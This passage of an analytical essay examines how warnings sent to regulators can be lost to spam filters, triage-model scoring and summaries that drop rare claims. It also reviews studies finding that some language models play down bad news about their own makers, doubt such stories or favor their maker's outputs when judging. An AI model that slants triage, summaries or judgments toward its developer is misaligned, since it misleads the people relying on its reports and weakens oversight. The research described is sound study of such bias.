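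WinRed's *GOP Unity Forces Google to Back Down* gives a different explanation, that blocklist companies had labeled Republican content "pro-Trump political warmongering". SURBL removed WinRed from its list on August 20, 2025. According to Horton (2025), a blogger who reposted the New York Post's report, SURBL's email announcing the removal did not explain the original listing, and Google confirmed that it had stopped using SURBL's data in Gmail. In March 2026, Townhall publicized a count of more than 12,000 emails, conducted by the Republican project Inbox.GOP. Inbox.GOP reported that the gap persisted, which suggests that the SURBL listing was not the whole cause. It also posted a Gmail warning that the destination of a link to a WinRed page had previously hosted phishing sites. This evidence fits the view in emailexpert's *The Reputation Service That Got Caught in Political Crossfire* that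 SURBL was only one signal among many.

Government intervention did little to establish the facts. On August 28, 2025, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering might break the law. His letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025), relied on press reports, public comments and a pending lawsuit, and offered no measurements. The letter doesn't mention the 2022 study by computer scientists at North Carolina State University, although Krebs writes that it cited the study and that political consultants wrote the study. Google replied that its filters "apply equally" whatever the sender's ideology, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with “partisan” spam filters*.

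The Republican National Committee (RNC) filed the lawsuit and lost its appeal on January 16, 2026. *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (Goldman, 2026) summarizes the court's reasons: the RNC was not a Gmail customer, the law on common carriers such as railroads fit email poorly, and a legal duty of care toward senders could discourage useful spam filtering. None of these reasons required the court to decide whether the filter was biased. A lower court had considered motive and called the RNC's claims "pure speculation", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026).

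The RNC's most interesting evidence was that its emails stopped going to spam once it sued in October 2022, even though it was sending more of them. The timing is suggestive, but the RNC could not see inside the filter, so it could not tell whether the cause was a correction by Google, a change in recipients' behavior or a change in its own mailing practices.

Since September 8, 2026, Google has let political campaigns and committees bypass Gmail's spam filter if they register with an election authority and pass identity and background checks. The exemption also requires that recipients mark no more than 0.3% of a campaign's emails as spam over 14 days (Greenwood, 2026, *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*). A similar exemption wouldn't help an anonymous engineer, who can't pass an identity check without giving up anonymity.

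The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations* concedes that the filtering may be legitimate but objects that a few companies still hold unaccountable power over political messages. The same objection applies to warnings about AI, because a sender whose warning disappears is no better off if the filter was neutral. But anyone who claims that filters single out these warnings would face the same difficulty as the RNC, with much less data.

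### How a triage model sorts messages

A message that passes the spam filter may still go unread because a triage model ranked it too low. An office that uses a language model for triage typically writes instructions that define its categories, explain what counts as urgent and specify the form of the answer. A program sends these instructions to the model with the text of each message, and the model returns labels such as "product safety, urgency 4 out of 5, credibility 2 out of 5". Ordinary software then uses the labels to assign the message to a desk and a place in the queue.

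Some errors happen before the model processes a message. The program that passes messages to the model might cut off a long one or leave out its attachments, so the model would classify an engineer's warning without the test logs that support it.

Category errors matter because a message's category determines who reads it. A product safety specialist might immediately see that a set of logs was alarming, while a clerk who handles general inquiries might not, even if the message had a high urgency score.

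Urgency is hard to judge from wording. The obvious clues, such as deadlines, injuries and words like "immediately", may all appear in an angry complaint about a billing error and be missing from a careful report about an AI system due for release in three months.

Credibility is even harder to judge, because the model usually has only the message. Unless the office gives it other tools, it can't call the engineer or check the logs against company records, so it has to rely on signs such as a named employer, technical detail and a clear account of events. These signs are sensible to look for, but a competent liar can fake them all, and an anonymous sender has to leave some out to avoid being identified.

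Other triage models learn from messages that staff have already sorted, so they copy the office's sorting habits, including the bad ones. A model trained on the decisions of the FDA staff who held back infant formula reports could learn to hold back similar ones.

The effect of a scoring error depends on the other messages in the queue. Suppose that in the office with 10,000 messages a week and time to read 500, the model gives 300 messages an urgency score of 5 and another 1,000 a score of 4. Staff read all 300, then have time for 200 of the 1,000. If they choose among the 4s at random, a warning that scores 4 has only a one-in-five chance of being read. In a week with fewer high scores, staff might have time for all the 4s, and the same error would not matter.

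A triage system can lose a warning even when the model has scored it correctly. Suppose the office ranks messages by urgency multiplied by credibility. An anonymous warning of serious danger might score 5 × 2 = 10, while a routine complaint from a well-known organization scores 3 × 4 = 12. Even if all four scores are fair, the complaint goes first because of the formula, which someone probably chose without thinking about whistleblowers.

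In emergency medicine, ranking an urgent case too low is called *undertriage*. Hospitals can measure it by comparing the priority a patient received on arrival with the care the patient turned out to need. An office has no such record for a message that nobody read, so it would have to plant test warnings to measure its own rate. Medical results may not apply directly to message triage, because a nurse can ask a patient another question, while a triage model usually has to decide from a single message. Virus Bulletin's spam tests don't measure undertriage because they stop tracking a message once it is delivered, so a filter with a perfect score could still pass warnings to a triage model that ranks half of them too low.

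### Whether a whistleblower's message looks suspicious

The engineer who wrote to a regulator used a new personal account, attached files and made an alarming claim. These choices all have innocent explanations, but they are also common in malicious mail. Răileanu and Luca describe an email about salary changes sent from a consumer Outlook account under a generic name, with little text and a Word document attached. The document linked to a page that installed malware. A filter trained to stop such emails might well treat the engineer's as suspicious.

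A filter that combines weak clues can assign a message a very high probability of being malicious. Suppose malicious and legitimate messages are equally common, and a new address is 6 times as common in malicious mail as in legitimate mail, an encrypted attachment 10 times and alarming language 8 times. If the clues are independent, the odds that a message with all three is malicious are 6 × 10 × 8 = 480 to 1, or a probability of 99.8%. If the message also followed earlier correspondence with the recipient, and such correspondence were 1,000 times as common in legitimate mail, the probability would drop to about 32%, but a first-time whistleblower has no earlier correspondence.

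I made up those ratios, and treating the clues as independent exaggerates the danger. People with a good reason to hide their identity often use a new address and encryption together, so the second clue should count for less than it does in the calculation. A good classifier can learn this from examples, though its training data may include very few genuine whistleblower messages.

The sender's address also affects filtering. A new account at a large provider at least uses a domain with an established reputation. An engineer who registers a new domain for extra privacy starts with no reputation and has to set up authentication correctly. Alaa's site, SMTPedia, reported in November 2026 that Outlook.com was bouncing mail from domains without DMARC.

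Encrypted attachments cause a different problem. An engineer may encrypt logs to keep them from an employer, but a scanner can't inspect the file without the key. The regulator's office then has to decide whether to deliver, quarantine or remove it. If the file is delivered, the triage model that decides whether staff should look at the warning can't read it either, and has to rely on the covering note.

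Staff can sometimes correct a filter by moving legitimate messages out of the spam folder. When Iqbal and colleagues did this every five days, the share of Republican emails that Gmail sent to spam fell from 67.6% to about 5%. Reading the emails had almost no effect, and moving them out of spam barely changed Outlook's filtering. WinRed says that Republican staffers later tried this with Gmail without success. Even when the method works, staff have to find one misfiled message before they can help later ones reach the inbox.

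Experiments with political email provide some evidence that links and rescues from the spam folder affect spam filtering. The idea that anonymity, encryption and alarming language make a genuine warning less likely to get through is only an inference from how filters work and what malicious mail looks like. I find it plausible for spam filters. For triage models, even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because alarming language could raise a message's urgency score while lowering its credibility score.

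Testers could adapt Targeted Victory's swapped-link test to measure how a warning's features affect its chance of getting through. They could write one realistic warning in calm and alarmed versions, then send each from old and new accounts, with and without an encrypted attachment. Comparing the eight combinations (2 × 2 × 2) would show each feature's effect and whether the features do more harm together. The testers would need many separate accounts, because a new account that sent the same alarming message hundreds of times would soon get a bad sender reputation.

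## What summaries leave out

A summary that describes the main themes of the week's mail will probably omit a warning that only one person sent.

*OmitEHR* (2026), a medical paper, defines an omission in a way that also works for mail. An omission is a sentence in a patient's record that is *salient*, meaning that it belongs in the summary, but that the summary doesn't *cover*. The paper treats salience and coverage as separate questions. The three levels of coverage are stating the information directly, reflecting it indirectly and leaving it out.

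Salience is harder to judge. The OmitEHR software learns from clinicians' past summaries to estimate how likely a clinician would be to include each sentence. An office could train similar software on its old mail reports. But if those reports only counted letters by topic, the software would learn to leave out a claim made by one person.

### One letter in four hundred

Suppose a legislator's office receives 400 letters about AI before a hearing. Of the writers, 150 fear for their jobs, 90 object to companies training models on artists' work, 70 worry about children and chatbots, 50 oppose a data center, and 39 call AI unsafe in general terms. In the remaining letter, a hospital pharmacist reports that an AI system for transcribing prescriptions sometimes drops the decimal point, so that a dose of 2.5 milligrams becomes 25. The pharmacist gives the software version and the dates, and encloses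 two examples.

The office asks a language model for a 400-word summary of the main themes, which leaves an average of one word for each of the 400 letters. If the model divided the space by frequency, letters about jobs would get 150 words and the pharmacist's letter would get one. More likely, the model would group the pharmacist with the 39 people who called AI unsafe and write that 10% of correspondents "raised safety concerns". That figure would be correct, and in OmitEHR's terms the summary would reflect the pharmacist's letter indirectly. But nobody reading the summary could act on the letter, because the summary would mention neither the prescription software nor the decimal point.

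Any report that ranks topics by volume, including the mail reports that congressional offices compile, would also rank the letter low. A summary designed to favor points that different groups agree on would rank it even lower, since only one person makes the claim.

Now suppose the office instead asks the model to list every specific, checkable claim about a particular AI system, including claims that appear in only one letter, with the letter's number. The list cites 30 letters. Some repeat half-remembered news stories, a few describe billing disputes with a chatbot company, and one is the pharmacist's. At two minutes a letter, staff can read all 30 in an hour, whereas reading all 400 would take more than 13 hours.

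The list beats reading 30 letters at random if its recall is above 7.5%. That threshold is low, but the case is invented, so it can't show whether a real model would put the pharmacist on the list.

### How well summaries represent minority views

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, tested how well language models summarize large numbers of opinions. They built a dataset, DeliberationBank, by asking 3,000 Americans for their views, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed the person's life.

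Five models then produced 750 summaries of these opinions. For each summary, Zhu and colleagues recruited six new people, who wrote down their own view of the question and then rated how well the summary represented that view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The researchers used most of the resulting 4,500 judgments to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict such ratings. They used it to score summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' averages ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62, and scores stopped improving once a model had about 100 opinions to summarize.

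To study minority views, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs but was only about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. In a revised version of the study, the average gap across all ten questions is about 0.036, compared with 0.001 between randomly chosen groups.

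The bias is consistent but small. One point on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 on DeliberationJudge's scale, so the largest gap is about two-thirds of a point on the raters' scale and the average gap is less than a third of a point.

DeliberationJudge is also an imperfect measure. Its scores for how well a summary represented someone's view had a correlation of 0.47 with human ratings, but only 0.20 on two questions outside its training data. If it tends to underrate how well summaries represent unusual opinions, some of the gap comes from the judge rather than the summaries.

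The prompt probably also mattered. Zhu and colleagues asked every model for "an overall summary of the comments" and told it to give any statistics as percentages. They didn't ask for rare points or factual claims, so the results show what models do by default. One letter in 400 is 0.25%, a figure few writers would report.

A lone warning could fare worse than these gaps suggest. A minority view held by 100 out of 1,000 people appears 100 times in the model's input, but the pharmacist's claim appears only once. Zhu and colleagues attribute the larger gap on tariffs to fewer people reporting a minority view, which would fit this concern. But the gap might instead be due to the tariff question having two fixed sides while the AI question was open-ended.

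Similarly, the literature review in *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites earlier findings that opinion summaries can amplify the majority's view and weaken the minority's, and that what language models treat as important matches human judgment only weakly.

### Where a message falls in the pile

A warning's position among the other messages may also affect whether it appears in the summary. The original version of DeliberationBank described summaries as sensitive to the order of the opinions, but an appendix to the revised version reports a test of two models that found no consistent effect.

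Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, found much clearer effects. They had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. To measure what the summaries kept, they gave each one to another model, asked it to reconstruct what each speaker had said, and compared the result with the original speech. Speakers left out of a summary scored close to zero.

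Speakers in the middle of a debate generally fared worst. Two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, left many of them out. For Claude Sonnet 4, the study's regression implies that the score falls from about 0.46 for a speech at the very start of a debate to 0.17 for one halfway through. For GPT-5, it implies a much smaller fall, from 0.50 to 0.42. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

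Cunningham and colleagues found that telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" had no significant effect on the order bias. Splitting the task into steps worked better. A model first summarized each speech separately under fixed headings, including the issue, the speaker's position, the argument and any proposal. It then combined all the issues into one summary, all the positions into another, and so on, before merging the results. With this method, the implied scores for Claude Sonnet 4 were 0.38 at the start of a debate and 0.26 in the middle, so early speakers lost some coverage and middle speakers gained some. In a shorter version, which merged the speech summaries in a single step, Gemma 3 and Phi-4 gave middle speakers about as little coverage as before.

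Other gaps persisted. Speakers of languages with less text online fared worse, even when the models worked from official English translations. Left-of-center parties fared better in most models' summaries, mainly because more of what they said was included. With Phi-4, the researchers could measure this party gap only after reducing the order effect, because the original summaries left out too many speakers from every party. An office that fixed one bias in its summaries might likewise find another that the first had hidden.

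The stepwise method would partly suit mail, because a model summarizing each letter separately would have to process the pharmacist's letter alone, and the office could add a heading for specific allegations. But the later steps would still have to reduce 400 short summaries to a page. The parliamentary debates averaged only about 25 speeches, and a good summary would normally name the politicians who gave them, whereas a summary of constituents' letters would not need to mention each writer.

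### Studies of public comments on federal rules

US agencies invite public comments on the rules they propose, and at least seven federal agencies use AI tools to help analyze those comments, according to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 42.3 million comments submitted to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. They compared human comments with text from language models on 558 sets of proposed rules. Of the claims GPT-5 mini made, 60.3% were about procedure, compared with 15.7% of human claims. Only 0.8% of the model's claims drew on personal experience, compared with 5.8% of human claims.

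The models in this test wrote their own comments on a proposed rule, so these figures aren't evidence that summaries drop personal experience. A language model has never worked in a hospital pharmacy, so it has little experience to argue from. But a model that summarizes the 400 letters has the pharmacist's account in its input and might keep it.

Spangher and colleagues extend their results to summaries. They warn that a tool that "lands on the procedural reading each time" would give an agency only what it already knew. Models may well have this tendency, but the experiment didn't test whether it carries over to summarizing. One result suggests that the problem would shrink, because a summarizer already has the information in front of it. On its own, GPT-5 made claims that matched a real commenter's 18.1% of the time. When the researchers supplied facts from comments on other rules, the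 figure rose to 24.7%. They concluded that the model had lacked information more than instructions.

The comments that the researchers couldn't read are more directly relevant to lost warnings. Only about 71% of the comments yielded usable text, because some records were unreachable and software couldn't read some of the PDFs. The share was 43% for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does much of the US government's technical work on AI. An agency presumably has better access to its own files, but it may also receive scanned letters and damaged attachments that its software can't read.

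The researchers also grouped near-identical comments and extracted claims only from representative ones. This is sensible for mass campaigns, in which thousands of people submit the same template. But if the pharmacist had signed an advocacy group's form letter and added two sentences about the decimal point, software that grouped the letter with the other copies could have dropped those sentences before any model summarized them.

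In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied sorting comments into themes, another step that comes before many summaries. They used 1,260 comments on a proposal about which foods a store must stock to accept food stamps. Four models identified whether a comment supported the proposal with 93% to 96% accuracy. But when the models chose their own theme labels, all four agreed on the theme of only 1.4% of comments, and they produced three or four different themes for 78%. An office could therefore check that its model identified supporters and opponents correctly and still not know whether another model would have sorted the same comments very differently.

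The researchers then gave the models 17 categories that nutrition researchers had developed for the same comments. All four models now agreed on about 30% of comments, but their accuracy on themes ranged from 41% to 70%. Najera and colleagues argue that the fixed categories hid disagreement without resolving it. Fixed categories are also a problem for warnings, because the people who write them can't include a danger they haven't thought of. If the legislator's office sorts letters into jobs, copyright, children, data centers and safety, the pharmacist's letter has to go under safety with the 39 general complaints.

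One of the food-stamp comments shows how a label can lose a specific claim. A convenience store worker wrote that the proposed stocking rule would cause perishable food to spoil. One model labeled the comment "Inventory waste", which keeps the point. The other three models' labels referred only to the burden or impact on small businesses. A human annotator also left out the spoiled food, writing that the rules would restrict convenience stores' ability to operate.

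Labeling has an advantage over summarizing because every comment gets a label, so none disappears at that stage. When the models created their own labels, they averaged between 137 and 237 themes each. A rare claim might have its own theme on a list that long, but could lose it if someone shortened the list to ten themes for a busy official.

### Opinions and factual claims

These studies are mostly about whether summaries and categories represent the public fairly. A summary that leaves out an opinion held by one person in 400 doesn't misrepresent the public very much. But the pharmacist's letter matters because, if the claim is true, patients could receive ten times the intended dose, however few people have written in about it.

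A warning is easy to omit from a summary of opinion because it is rare, but its content could make it easier to find. A model can look for a product name, a version number, a date or an account of a malfunction, which an unusual opinion may not contain. Evidence that summaries underrepresent minority opinions therefore can't show how often a model would miss a warning it had been instructed to look for.

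For a closer comparison, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026), in *Gavel*, asked 12 models to summarize 100 civil rights lawsuits, some with several hundred thousand words of documents. The prompt defined 26 kinds of information to include where relevant, such as the filing date, the judge's name and the terms of any settlement. The researchers compared the models' summaries with those by legal experts.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, captured about 55% of the checklist information in the experts' summaries. It scored 0.97 out of 1 on filing dates but only 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on the three kinds of settlement information. Settlement terms appeared in 8 of the 100 cases, usually near the end of the documents. The models often left out rare information even though they had been prompted to include it, so the instruction "mention any safety defects" in the office's prompt might not be enough.

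Dou and colleagues also tried extracting the information without writing a summary. Software split the documents into chunks and asked a model about one item at a time, adding any answers to a running list. Recall was on average 28.2 percentage points higher than in summaries by the five best models, at about 75% compared with 47%. For settlements, the gain was 36.6 points. This is good evidence for asking a model separate questions about important facts, as in the office's second instruction.

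Some of that gain probably comes from the extra length. A running list can keep growing, while most of the leading models wrote only 500 to 800 words about the longest cases, compared with the experts' average of about 1,200. A summary that short has to leave things out even if the model has found them. The office could get part of the benefit by allowing longer summaries.

Extraction also added many wrong entries. Once the model had recorded an incorrect answer, the error tended to stay on the list. On a measure that penalizes both missing and wrong entries, the best version of this method scored 38.8 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 46.9 when it read each case whole and answered one question at a time. An office looking for warnings could reasonably accept many wrong entries, provided staff still have time to check the list. A wrong entry takes a few minutes to read, while a missing one could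 leave a dangerous product in use.

The legal test was easier than the office's task in one way, because lawyers know in advance that a case may have a settlement, while the legislator's staff don't know that prescription software might drop a decimal point. Dou and colleagues also measured how well the models' summaries matched facts that the experts had included from outside the checklist. The best model scored only 17.3 out of 100. Experts can reasonably disagree about which extra facts matter, so the score doesn't measure omission alone, but it suggests that "list anything important" is harder to follow than "list any settlement". The office's second instruction falls between the two, because it describes a kind of claim without naming the defect.

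A warning that makes it into a summary can still lose the details staff need to check it. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* cites a 2025 study in which summaries of scientific papers often dropped details that limited a finding's scope. An entry that said "AI system gets doses wrong" would leave out the software version and the dates, and a busy reader might dismiss it as another general complaint. If the entry gives the letter's number, staff can at least go back to the original.

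A tired clerk might summarize no better than these models. Zhu et al. and Cunningham et al. compared models with one another, not with people who summarized the same material. Dou et al. treated the experts' summaries as the right answer, so their test couldn't reveal what the experts had missed. Those experts also spent one to four hours on each case, more time than most offices could give each piece of mail.

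The 75% recall for extraction is higher than the human averages in the legal searches that Grossman and Cormack reviewed, but the tasks differ too much to compare directly. Reading hundreds of similar letters is tedious, and a clerk could easily miss the pharmacist's letter. Yet a clerk who did notice a tenfold overdose would probably mention it to a colleague, even if the mail report had no place for it. A model told to summarize the main themes is more likely to report only those themes.

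## Whether models play down warnings about their own makers

An office that screens its mail with a language model may receive a warning about the company that built the model. Few offices would let an employee of an accused company sort the complaints against it. A model has no salary or shares to protect, but it could still play down bad news about its maker more than other bad news. Several research teams have tested whether models do this.

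### Partiality in discussions of bad news

Finke and Casper preregistered their test, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting results. They gathered 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mainly from the New York Times and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They gave the stories to 21 models, three from each company, using 25 prompt templates that resembled a chatbot user's questions. Some templates asked whether a story was accurate or whether the company needed more regulation, and two asked for a summary.

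Another model graded each answer from 1 to 5 on its language, substance and completeness, and Finke and Casper averaged the three grades. Answers that presented the company favorably or left out damaging information got high grades.

Some companies have worse scandals and some models are gentler about everyone, so comparing these averages directly would be misleading. The researchers used a regression that adjusts for the story, the answering model, the template and the grader. A company's *partiality score* is the extra favor its models show it after these adjustments.

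Suppose a company's models average 2.8 on stories about their maker and 2.4 on other stories, a gap of 0.4. If other companies' models average 2.5 and 2.4 on the same two sets, 0.1 of that gap comes from the stories themselves, which leaves 0.3. The scale is four points long, so the partiality score is 0.3/4, or 0.075. A score of 1 would mean the models were as favorable as possible to their maker and as unfavorable as possible to everyone else.

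| Company | Partiality score | 95% confidence interval | Points on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | −0.04 |

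xAI's score of about 0.15 means that its models treated xAI's controversies more favorably by roughly 0.6 of a point on a five-point scale. Finke and Casper say that one could call these models 15% partial, but they think the figure understates the effect, because no usable model could come close to a score of 1.

There is strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favor their own makers. The researchers found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google, and the confidence intervals suggest that any favoritism by these models is smaller than that of OpenAI's models.

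One of the more extreme answers concerned a blog post about an OpenAI model that had invented grades for medical residency applicants. GPT-5.5 advised the user to take no action against OpenAI and said that the evidence didn't support the post's title. Finke and Casper picked this example because it was unusually favorable. It shows how a model can play down a report by questioning the evidence, as a triage model does when it gives a message a low credibility score.

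### How well the result holds up

The graders could have been biased themselves. Finke and Casper used graders from all seven companies and didn't tell them which model had written each answer. They then ran the same analysis on the graders and found no significant favoritism.

A model might also doubt a story because it describes events from after the model's training data ends. Adjusting for this barely changed the scores; Anthropic's fell from 0.047 to 0.045.

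The checks don't cover how the stories were chosen. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated how damaging each candidate story was, and those ratings largely determined which ones entered the test. If its ratings favored milder stories about Google, Google's models would have had less to play down.

Partiality also varies between versions of a model, so an office can't assume that a result for one version applies to the next. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.133, while the newer V4 Pro scored 0.048. In all four companies with significant partiality, the newest model scored lowest, although GPT-5.5 (0.031) barely differed from GPT-4o (0.032). Finke and Casper suggest that models may be getting less partial, that newer ones may be better at recognizing a test, or that the pattern may be a coincidence.

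### Forecasts, career advice and grading

Other tests have found smaller or less consistent effects. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) showed models a post by Gary Marcus, a critic of large language models, with an AI company tagged at the end. They asked for the probability that such models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035 at any company, so the tag should have made no difference. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2 percentage points higher when the post tagged Anthropic, its maker. Two GPT models showed no change when the post tagged OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9 points lower when the post tagged Google, mainly because of one of the three wordings tested.

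In a second test, the user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude Opus 4.7 put the probability 6.5 points lower when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. The gap was 3.2 points for Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for Opus 4.6. The GPT models again showed no bias, and Gemini again leaned slightly against Google.

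A reader disputed this second result in the comments on *Value leakage*, the team's summary of the paper on the Alignment Forum. The reader reanalyzed the published data for Opus 4.8 and found that the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI varied about fivefold across the three wordings. Gemini, which is not an Anthropic model, also gave its lowest estimate when the user mentioned Anthropic, a pattern that accounted for most of the apparent favoritism. Both models may have been responding to something about Anthropic as an investment. The team replied that its other tests were less ambiguous and still showed Claude models favoring Anthropic, but agreed that 20 wordings would have been better than three.

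One of those other tests was more like filtering because the model had to choose what to mention. A user with an interesting job had an offer of a duller, better-paid one and asked for relevant research papers. One paper, on how employees can make their work more meaningful, tends to support taking the duller job. Claude Fable 5 listed it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user already worked there. A user who saw only one of these lists could not notice the difference.

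Betley and colleagues also asked coding agents to pick the best of four answers, all written by the same model but labeled as the work of different ones. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent picked the answer labeled Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and the one labeled GPT-4o 26% of the time. OpenAI's agent favored the GPT-4o label on general questions but not on proofs. Telling the agents to load only the data needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. Telling them to load only the questions and answers, without the labels, removed it in both.

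Some tests have found almost no favoritism. *AURA-Eval* (2026) used a panel of three models to judge whether AI agents had acted safely. To check for bias, the researchers replaced the judge made by the same company as the agent's model with one from DeepSeek, for four of the agents' models. The share of behavior rated safe changed by at most 2 percentage points, and no change was statistically detectable. The two judges that stayed on each panel may have masked some bias. *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes favoritism of less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale when that model rated transcripts labeled as Claude's. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, showed more.

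The results suggest that some language models, but not all, are biased toward their own makers. Claude models favored Anthropic in most of the tests, GPT models favored OpenAI weakly or not at all, and Google's models showed no favoritism or leaned against Google. xAI's and DeepSeek's models had the highest partiality scores, but Betley and colleagues didn't include them in their own-company tests, so their results come from only one study.

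### Where a tilt could come from

Finke and Casper offer three explanations for partiality, which may overlap: the company intended it, the company caused it unintentionally, or the model developed during training a tendency to protect its maker's reputation. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

There is some evidence that developers can deliberately bias a model. Finke and Casper cite a statement by xAI's head of engineering that someone had changed the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, to exclude sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, DiResta describes a later incident that xAI blamed on an unauthorized change. Such instructions are part of the *system prompt*, the standing text that a chatbot receives before each conversation. An office that runs the same model with its own system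 prompt wouldn't necessarily inherit them, but it would inherit a bias from training.

Finke and Casper also cite Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, in which Anthropic asks Claude to be cautious about harming the company's reputation. But that passage concerns harm from Claude's own actions, and Anthropic also writes in the document that its interests should get no special weight when Claude decides how to help users. The passage is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic intended Claude to play down bad news.

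The case for a side effect of training is stronger. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match their own names and competitors' names with positive and negative words. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o favored GPT over Gemini 98% of the time. Through OpenAI's API, where no system prompt identified the model, the figure was 53%, close to chance. The preference returned when the researchers added a line identifying the model as ChatGPT, and it switched to Gemini when the line identified the model as Gemini.

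The models' preferences between companies also changed with the identity the prompt gave them, even when both the model and its maker were fictional. A developer trying to protect its own reputation would have no reason to train a model this way. The cause seems more likely to be a general association between "me" and "good", perhaps learned from human writing.

That association can't fully explain Finke and Casper's results, because the prompts they published don't identify who made the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no partiality in their test, although it had favored Google in Lehr and colleagues' word test when the prompt identified it as Gemini. This fits the idea that a model needs information about its identity to favor its maker. But GPT-4o showed slight partiality toward OpenAI without that information in the prompt, so something else in its training may have contributed.

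Text that outsiders publish may also bias a model. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers closer to Beijing's position in Chinese than in English.

### From discussing a warning to passing it on

None of these experiments measured whether a model would keep a warning from the person who should read it. Finke and Casper came closest with their two summary templates, but they didn't report separate results for them. Those results would also have covered only summaries of single articles, which can soften the news and still include it, whereas a summary of a week's mail might omit it.

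Their finding about credibility is more worrying. A keyword search flagged Anthropic's models for doubting that a story was real in 22% of answers about Anthropic, compared with 9% of answers about other companies. The search was crude, and the Anthropic stories were more recent, which may explain part of the gap. But a model won't have seen a whistleblower's claim in training either. If a triage model is quicker to doubt unfamiliar claims about its maker, it will give an engineer's warning about that company a lower credibility score.

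Even a small bias could matter for warnings close to the cut-off. Suppose a triage model scores credible warnings from 1 to 5, the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and staff read every message that scores above 3. Staff would then read about 84% of the warnings. If the model scored warnings about its maker 0.59 lower, the equivalent of xAI's partiality, staff would read about 60% of them. With OpenAI's 0.14, they would read about 79%. The distribution is invented, and nobody knows whether bias in discussion carries over to triage scores.

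A triage prompt might well reduce the effect. Many of Finke and Casper's templates asked for opinions, such as whether to boycott the company, and such questions leave more room for favoritism than asking whether a message contains test logs. But asking for neutrality may not be enough. When Lehr and colleagues told models to be "neutral and unbiased" in evaluating job candidates and technology, the models still favored the option aligned with their assigned identity 64.9% of the time, down from 65.6%.

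A model that returns only a triage score also can't disclose a possible conflict of interest. In the career test, Claude Fable 5 mentioned one in more than half of its answers when the job offer came from Anthropic, and a user could take that into account. A clerk who sees only "credibility 2 out of 5" gets no such disclosure and may not even know which company's model produced the score.

A filter's bias in favor of its own maker would affect only warnings about that company. A sender could avoid this bias by also writing to an office that uses another company's filter, though that would not avoid the errors that models from different companies share. If a sender can reach only one office, the bias could still determine whether the warning gets through.

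### A name-swap test for filters

Giving triage models warnings that differ only in the name of the accused company would settle the question, but nobody appears to have published such a test. Lehr and colleagues came close when they asked models to rate the safety of a medical chatbot for a hospital. When the prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it rated the chatbot 4.77 out of 7 if GPT powered it and 4.61 if Gemini did. When the prompt identified GPT-4o as Gemini, it rated the GPT version 4.57 and the Gemini version 5.12. Across all their evaluations of job candidates and technology, models significantly favored the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests. Those models are now old, and the prompts described products for sale, not warnings about them.

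*Telling an LLM who made it changes which vendor it recommends* describes a similar experiment in which four newer models compared vendor proposals that were identical except for the vendor's name. The models did this both with and without information about who had made them.

Audits of medical triage are a good model for a test on warnings. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) changes a patient's name and gender while keeping the symptoms and medical history the same, and excludes cases such as pregnancy where the swap would make no sense. In a test on warnings, testers would change the company's name and the names of its products and executives, and exclude any warning that is plausible for only one company. They would also include a fictional company for comparison. To check whether warnings about AI are played down more than other warnings, they could add equally serious ones about, say, a medical device.

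Each company's model would then process the warnings about every company. Suppose a filter built on company A's model passes 70% of warnings about A and 80% of the same warnings when they are about B, a gap of 10 points. If a filter built on B's model passes 74% and 80%, its gap is 6 points, so only 4 of the 10 points are specific to A's model. The other 6 might come from something both models learned about A, such as a reputation for attracting false accusations. This comparison would avoid the problem that the Alignment Forum reader found in the investment test.

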